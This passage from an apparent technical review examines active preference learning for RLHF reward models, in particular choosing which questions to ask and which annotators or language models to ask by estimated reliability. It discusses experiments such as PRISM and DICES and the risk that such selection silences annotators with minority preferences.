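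Dual selection again had the lowest error in a version of the simulation where utility was not a simple weighted sum. The results varied a lot by chance, though. The generalised variance of random selection was 27 times higher with a batch size of 1 than with a batch size of 100, although batch size makes no difference to a system that chooses at random.

Liu and colleagues also tested their method with wrong β values. They added a random error to each value, between 0 and a maximum of 1, 2 or 3, and report that the method remained stable. Having 20 teachers to choose from helps explain this. Even with errors of up to 3, the teacher with the highest apparent β in a subject would have a true β of about 1.7 on average, compared with 1.9 for the best teacher and 1.0 for a random one. A project with three teachers would be much less protected against such errors.

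In a final test, the system made better decisions when β ranged from 0 to 3 than when it ranged from 0 to 1. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the wider choice of teachers. But the wider range also triples the average β, so better answers alone could explain the result.

### Language models and real people as teachers

The remaining experiments use real questions and answers, but only one of them involves human teachers.

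| Experiment | Teachers | Source of the β values |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole and walker | Four programs | Set by the researchers |
| Dual active learning simulations | 20 programs | Set by the researchers |
| Anthropic and UltraFeedback datasets | Three language models | Estimated from the models' answers |
| PRISM dataset | 14 groups of people | Estimated from the people's scores |

Liu and colleagues compared selection methods on two datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF is the set of chatbot comparisons that Xu and colleagues also used, and UltraFeedback contains responses from many language models to about 64,000 prompts. Neither dataset shows how reliable individual annotators are, so Liu and colleagues used the language models Qwen2.5-7B, Yi-1.5-34B and GLM-4-9B as teachers. They sorted the questions into five groups by similarity and let each method request 5,000 answers from a pool of 32,000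 pairs. They measured reward accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Dual selection did best on both datasets, though the paper shows this only as curves. Selection took about six hours of computing with batches of 50 and under three with batches of 100.

The experiment artificially required each language model's five β values to add up to 10, so all three models had the same average β even if one was much better overall. The system could match models to subjects but could not learn that one model was worse on average. It also started with a good deal of information not counted in the 5,000 answers, because Liu and colleagues estimated β using a reward model they had fitted to the original data's labels.

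For PRISM, they turned people's scores into 42,306 comparisons and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They estimated the weights and the β values together. To fix the scale, they set every group's β to 1 on the first topic. Fixing one group's value would have been enough, so fixing the other 13 assumes that all groups are equally reliable on that topic. The training data contain an average of only about 110 comparisons for each combination of group and topic, and probably far fewer for some, so many of the estimates are rough.

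The paper also leaves out how the system obtained an answer from the group it selected. Each PRISM comparison comes from one person, who belongs to one group. If the system selected a different group, it may have used the recorded answer anyway, so that the selection changed only the β attached to the answer. Or it may have generated an answer from the fitted model, so that the teacher was a simulation based on real people. Alternatively, the system may have considered only the group that had answered, so that the question determined the teacher. None of these procedures sends a question to a person chosen for their expertise.

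Liu and colleagues also tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench and in a best-of-N test. RewardBench is a set of tests in which one of two answers is known to be better. They used three of its tests of general instructions, from AlpacaEval, and six of computer code, from HumanEvalPack. In the best-of-N test, the reward model picked one of the two to four answers that PRISM has for each question. The score is the average rating, out of 100, that people had given to the picked answers. The table averages the RewardBench results within each group of tests and gives the figures for batches of 50 and then 100.

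| What the system selects | General instructions | Code | Rating of the picked answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77%, 79% | 55%, 57% | 68.7, 69.3 |
| Teacher only | 83%, 82% | 55%, 56% | 69.3, 69.1 |
| Question only | 80%, 76% | 55%, 54% | 68.4, 68.4 |
| Question and teacher | 87%, 87% | 59%, 59% | 69.7, 69.8 |

Dual selection came first in every column, with its clearest lead on general instructions. On code, all the reward models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

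Dual selection's lead in the best-of-N test was small. Liu and colleagues report that it was statistically significant against every other method, but the results for random selection are a reason for caution. They differ by 0.57 points between the two batch sizes, which can only be chance, and dual selection beat random selection by only 0.51 points with batches of 100. If the significance tests compared questions within a run, they would not have captured this variation between runs.

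In the best-of-N test, selecting only the questions did worse than selecting nothing at both batch sizes, although it had been the most valuable single choice in the simulation. One possible reason is that the D-optimal criterion favors pairs with unusual features. This is efficient if utility is a weighted sum of the features, but otherwise what is learned from unusual pairs may not apply to ordinary ones.

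### When only the order matters

D-optimality may also be the wrong criterion, because it favors precise estimates of all the weights, while reward accuracy and best-of-N depend only on which answer scores higher. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a system should concentrate on near-ties because those are the pairs it is most likely to misorder.

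Zhao and Jun's simpler method subtracts the size of each pair's estimated gap from its margin of error, and the system then asks about the pair with the highest result. Suppose one pair's gap is estimated as 5, give or take 3, and another's as 0.2, give or take 1. The results are −2 and 0.8, so the system asks about the second pair. Choosing the pair with the largest margin of error would select the first, although its order is already clear.

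The paper proves that the difference can be large. For example, 100 pairs might each depend on a different weight, with a gap of 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the last. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule based on width needs about 10,000 answers to get every order right, while the paper's method needs about 200. The width rule needs more because it measures every gap as finely as the smallest one requires.

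Dual active learning is less wasteful than a rule based only on width, because p(1 − p) lowers the score of a pair whose order is clear. But it also chooses the teacher, and a noisier teacher can offset that reduction. In the law pair above, a noisier teacher raised the score almost fivefold by making mistakes that reveal the size of the gap. Those mistakes add little when only the order matters and it is already clear.

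Zhao and Jun's argument implies a simple rule for choosing between teachers, though they don't do this themselves. In a near-tie, the information in a teacher's answer is again about β²/4, so the best teacher to ask is the one with the highest β in the subject. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this rule. Under it, a system that only needs to rank answers could look for near-ties and send each one to the strongest specialist, without calculating which teacher's mistakes would be most revealing.

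## Differences of values, and selection with real annotators

Sending each question to the strongest specialist works only if the specialists want what everyone else wants. The selection methods described so far assume that all teachers share one utility function and differ only in how often they make mistakes. Freedman and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and leave conflicting values to social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group decision. These methods treat every answer that contradicts the true ranking as a mistake, so they cannot distinguish a teacher with unusual preferences from a careless one.

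### How a minority drops out

Suppose a developer has 100 teachers and asks two kinds of question. Half the questions compare an accurate answer with an inaccurate one, and every teacher prefers the accurate answer by one unit. The other half compare a detailed answer with a brief one. Here 80 teachers prefer the detailed answer by one unit, and 20 prefer the brief one by the same amount. All 100 have β = 2, so each picks the answer they prefer 88% of the time. The figures below come from the choice formula, not from an experiment.

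1. The system asks everyone equally often and treats them all as having β = 2. It correctly estimates a gap of 1 for accuracy. The detailed answer wins 73% of the comparisons about length, so the system estimates that it is better by about 0.5.
2. The system checks each teacher's answers against these estimates. The best-fitting β is about 2.6 for the majority and 0.6 for the minority.
3. It sends its next questions to the teachers with the highest β, who all belong to the majority. Going by their answers alone, detail matters as much as accuracy.
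4. It checks the minority's earlier answers against the new model. They match it on 88% of the accuracy questions and 12% of the length questions, or 50% overall. The best-fitting β is now 0, so their answers no longer count.

The 20 teachers were as careful as everyone else, but the system still lost their preferences. The data would look better by the usual checks, because two teachers who judge the same pair for length agree 60% of the time at the start and 79% of the time once only the majority remains.

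The loss can change what the system does. Suppose a detailed answer contains an error that lowers its utility to every reader by 0.8 units. With this answer instead of a brief, correct one, the majority gains 0.2 and the minority loses 1.8. If everyone's utility counts on the same scale, the average reader loses 0.2. The system would choose the brief answer after step 1 and the detailed one after step 4.

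Giving each teacher a separate β for each subject solves only part of the problem. The minority would keep its β of 2 on accuracy, but its best-fitting β on length would be −2. A system that allowed negative values would count the minority's votes for the brief answer as votes for the detailed one. The PRISM experiment by Liu and colleagues, which estimated a β for each group of people on each topic, could likewise have recorded a group's different preferences as low reliability.

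Minorities can lose out even if the system asks everyone equally. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) uses controlled preference data to argue that fitting one objective to a mixed population systematically serves minority groups worse. Selection can add to this by reducing the minority's share of the data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines MaxMin-RLHF, a method that trains a language model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. The minority's scores fell as its share of the data shrank, and they came close to the majority's only when that share was at least about 20%. A selection rule that stops asking the minority could therefore prevent a method like MaxMin-RLHF from protecting it.

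### Telling disagreement from error

In the example, the detailed answer wins 73% of the comparisons about length. It would win the same share if all 100 teachers preferred it by one unit and had β = 1. If each person answers only one question, the data fit both explanations equally well. Asking the same person the same question again can separate them:

| | Everyone prefers detail, β = 1 | 80 prefer detail, 20 prefer brevity, β = 2 |
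|---|---|---|
| Share of answers favouring detail | 73% | 73% |
| Two people agree with each other | 61% | 60% |
| One person gives the same answer twice | 61% | 79% |

If people differ only by chance, they agree with themselves no more often than with each other. Asking 100 people the same question twice would identify the right explanation about 98% of the time. This figure assumes that people don't remember their first answer, so the developer would have to wait before asking again. Asking about several different pairs that test the same preference would also work, provided that each person's taste is the same from pair to pair.

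*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a rate of self-agreement similar to the rates of agreement between experts in other studies. The comparison is inconclusive because the rates come from different people judging different material. A useful test would measure both rates on the same pairs.

Repeating a comparison shows whether an annotator's choice is stable, but not whether it is a mistake. One annotator may reliably choose the brief answer because they like brevity, and another because they wrongly believe that the extra details are false. Their choices would be identical, however many comparisons they answered. Repetition also can't distinguish an annotator who doesn't care about length from one who doesn't pay attention to it, since both answer at random.

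Explanations provide some of the missing evidence. Gruber and colleagues describe a study by Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2024) in which annotators explained their labels and a second round of judgements checked whether these were valid. A dissenting label is probably a real difference of view if its explanation is sound, and probably an error if nobody can defend it. Collecting and checking explanations takes more of people's time, so a developer might ask for them only on questions where a teacher repeatedly contradicts the model. Gruber and colleagues note that most work avoids the problem by treating either all variation as noise or all of it as legitimate.

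### What annotators are for

Whether a developer should try to keep the minority's answers depends on why it asks people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes and prefers. Or they can have authority, so their judgements count because of whom they represent, even when no correct answer exists.

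The last column of the table applies his distinctions to selection by estimated β.

| Role | Whom to choose | Does it make sense to choose by reliability? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Yes, with the designers' answers as the standard |
| Evidence about facts | People with expertise in the subject | Yes |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | Only to find people who report those views accurately |
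| Authority | A random, representative sample | No |

If annotators have authority because they are a random sample of the public, picking them by expected usefulness removes the basis of that authority. The system could still choose its questions actively while selecting annotators at random. Uniform querying, the baseline in the earlier experiments, is then the right policy, provided that the pool is representative.

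Coyne argues that the loss of the 20 teachers in the example is not necessarily unfair. The length of an answer is largely a matter of style, which he thinks designers may decide themselves, although they might want evidence about what their customers like. If the same 20 people had instead differed over whether an answer was offensive, the system would have misjudged the community's standards. He calls the failure to consider minority preferences where ethics requires it "majoritarian collapse", and attributes it partly to procedures that remove outliers or average their answers away.

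He therefore recommends a separate procedure for each quality. A developer could ask experts whether a medication dose is correct, a representative sample whether a phrase is offensive, and a body with democratic authority whether the model should take sides in a political controversy. Selecting teachers by β would fit the question about the dose. The developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts in the final reward, and Coyne points out that this raises the same question of who should decide.

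### Quotas and audits

Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could correlate with seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system with biased estimates could ask some groups too rarely. Prices can have the same effect if experts charge more because they belong to privileged groups. They suggest limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions and auditing the β estimates for demographic bias. They don't test either remedy or measure how much it would reduce accuracy.

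The choice formula can be used to estimate how many extra questions a quota requires. Suppose everyone shares one utility function, but one group has β = 0.5 and the rest have β = 2. At a utility gap of 1, reserving 20% of the questions for the less reliable group reduces the average information per answer by 17%, so the system needs 21% more questions for the same precision. Even if everyone in that group were guessing, it would need only 25% more. These figures assume that the system weights each answer by the teacher's true β.

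If the groups want different things, the developer has to let their utilities differ, for instance by fitting a reward model for each group, as well as set a quota on questions. A quota alone would not help in the example, because the system gives the minority a β of 0 and so would ignore their answers however many it collected. Once each group has its own model, the quota determines how precise each model is. With 20% of the answers, the minority's estimates have twice the standard error of the majority's. An equal split would reduce the minority's standard error by 37% and increase the majority's by 26%.

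If the developer tests the reward model on comparisons by the remaining majority, including the minority may seem to make the model less accurate, even though it now describes the whole population better.

An audit that compared β across groups would quickly find the problem in the example, but a low β alone would not reveal the cause. The next step is to look at each subject separately. The minority agrees with the model on only 12% of the length questions, which carelessness can't explain, because even a guesser would agree on half. Ten such answers from one person are usually enough to tell the two apart, since a guesser would agree with the model on at most two about 5% of the time, and a member of the minority would do so 89% of the time. The remaining possibilities are that the person misread the instructions or wants something different, and the person's explanation can usually show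 which.

A demographic audit works only if the disagreement is between groups the developer has recorded. People who like brief answers may be of every age and background, so each group's average β could be about the same.

### Selecting for representation

Some selection rules look for differences in how people answer instead of relying on demographic groups. In van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, the system first picks a piece of text and then picks one annotator to label it. The aim is to represent minority and majority views equally, following John Rawls's principle that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members. They compared random choice with three rules:

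- Ask the annotator who has most often given the label that is rarest so far.
- Ask the annotator whose previous texts are least similar to this one.
- Ask the annotator whose record of texts and labels is least like the other annotators' records.

The researchers tested the rules by revealing labels from existing datasets to a small language model. One dataset, DICES, contains 990 chatbot conversations. A pool of 172 people judged them safe, unsafe or unclear, and each conversation received 73 judgements on average. Under the paper's settings, each round collected one more label for every training conversation, so the system's only real choice was whom to ask.

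The next table shows the results on DICES. The scores measure the divergence between the model's predictions and people's labels, so lower is better and zero means a perfect match. The last column covers the 10% of annotators whose labels the model predicted worst.

| Whom the system asks | All annotators' labels combined | Average annotator | Worst-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random annotator | 0.100 | 0.186 | 0.453 |
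| The one who most often gives the rarest label | 0.101 | 0.187 | 0.450 |
| The one least familiar with such texts | 0.103 | 0.186 | 0.447 |
| The one least like the others | 0.142 | 0.203 | 0.370 |

Asking the annotator least like the others reduced the divergence for the worst-served tenth by 18%, but increased the divergence from the combined labels by 42%. One would expect this, because the rule asks unusual people more often than their share of the pool. Random choice, which represents views in proportion to how common they are, gave close to the best match to the overall distribution. The better rule therefore depends on whether the developer wants to represent the community accurately or give more weight to the people whom an accurate picture serves badly.

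The other two rules made almost no difference on DICES, and none of the three helped much elsewhere. On a set of tweets labelled for moral content by 23 people, the score for the worst-served tenth stayed between 0.243 and 0.249 when the system picked tweets at random. On a set of social media comments labelled by about 8,000 people, random choice scored 0.489 and the other rules 0.478 to 0.480. These are averages of three runs, so the small differences could be due to chance. Van der Meer and colleagues conclude that their approach needs a large and varied pool of annotators. The tweet and comment datasets have only three or four labels per text, so the system had few people to choose from.

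The rules also treat every unusual record as a legitimate view, so a rule for finding minorities may select a person who clicks at random or always clicks the same rare label. Repeating questions to check for consistency would help to exclude people who click at random, but not those who always give the same label. The experiments involved classifying text, so they don't show how such rules would affect a reward model.

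After collecting the answers, developers can also decide whose preferences count. Coyne discusses "jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues (2022) that models every annotator in a dataset and lets the developer choose which people or groups decide, and in what proportion. The developer could then ask more questions of groups whose preferences are hard to predict without giving those groups more influence. But the method can't recover the views of people the system never asked.

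### Availability, batches and fatigue

Most of the earlier selection rules assume that the best teacher is always available and answers immediately. If an expert can answer only ten questions a day, the system has to decide which questions to give the expert. With the earlier example of an expert with β = 2 and a worker with β = 0.5, the expert's answer on a near-tie provides 0.94 more units of information about the gap than the worker's, compared with 0.36 more at a gap of 1. The expert should therefore get the closest pairs, unless the system already has enough information about them.

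When answers are slow to arrive, it is impractical to wait for each one before choosing the next teacher. Liu and colleagues' language-model experiments used 5,000 answers, which their teachers, also language models, could give immediately. If people took a day to return each answer, collecting them one at a time would take almost 14 years. With batches of 50, it would take 100 days, and with batches of 100, 50 days. Larger batches save time, but the system must choose more of its questions before it can learn from earlier answers.

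Choosing the same teachers repeatedly can also tire them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, lists fatigue among the influences on human judgements. Suppose the best teacher's β falls from 2 to 1 during a long session. At a gap of 1, the information in each answer drops from 0.42 to 0.20, less than the 0.34 that a rested teacher with β = 1.5 would provide. Regular test questions could reveal the decline, and a daily limit for each teacher might prevent it.

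### What developers disclose

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examines public documents, up to the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, on the language models GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini and Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba). The developers mostly explained what form of feedback they collected, but gave few details of how they selected and trained annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. Chalkidis also criticises recent documents for not disclosing how developers collect human feedback.

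Coyne examines more specific accounts from 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, to their own preferences. They rejected applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, though this cut-off was flexible. If they had shared the majority's taste in the worked example, an average member of the minority would have agreed with them half the time and fallen below the cut-off. Anthropic's researchers chose workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and banned a small number whose data were very poor. They did not filter workers by agreement.

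Both companies were deciding who could join the pool, not who should answer the next question. Most deployed systems still use fixed batches, according to Freedman and colleagues, and these leave little room for choosing teachers as the system learns. But developers publish so little about their annotators that outsiders can't tell whether any developer selects teachers question by question.

### Active questions and crowd-sourced answers

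Evidence from real annotators is a reason for caution about results from simulated ones. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested five ways of representing a neural reward model's uncertainty. Each had an active version, which chose the question expected to be most informative, and a random version. They used 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. After eight starting answers, each version could ask 60 questions.

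Zhou and Biyik first used simulated teachers who followed the Boltzmann formula and picked the worse behaviour in roughly 5–15% of comparisons. Three of the five methods learned significantly faster with active questions than with random ones. Their own method did slightly better with active questions, but the difference could have been due to chance. The remaining method did slightly worse.

Zhou and Biyik then replaced the simulated answers with comparisons that another research group had collected from crowd workers. None of the five reward models predicted people's choices well, and no active version outperformed its random version. Zhou and Biyik suggest that the workers had conflicting preferences, which the methods can't represent because they are designed to learn from a single annotator.

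That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The workers may instead have made more mistakes than the simulated teachers, or made mistakes that don't depend on the utility gap. The test with human answers also used five runs per task rather than 12, so it was less likely to detect a small advantage.

If conflicting values were the cause, active querying could make the problem worse. Gruber and colleagues point out that where people legitimately disagree, uncertainty about an answer can be a permanent feature of the question. A system that treats that uncertainty as ignorance may keep asking about contested pairs, even though more answers won't produce agreement.

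The result suggests that an advantage measured with simulated teachers who obey the choice formula may disappear with people who don't. Research on teacher selection relies heavily on such simulations, so its results may not hold with real annotators either. However, the systems in this experiment chose only the questions, not who answered them, so their failure is not evidence for or against choosing teachers. Testing that would require a pool of real annotators and a system that can track who gave each answer and choose whom to ask next.
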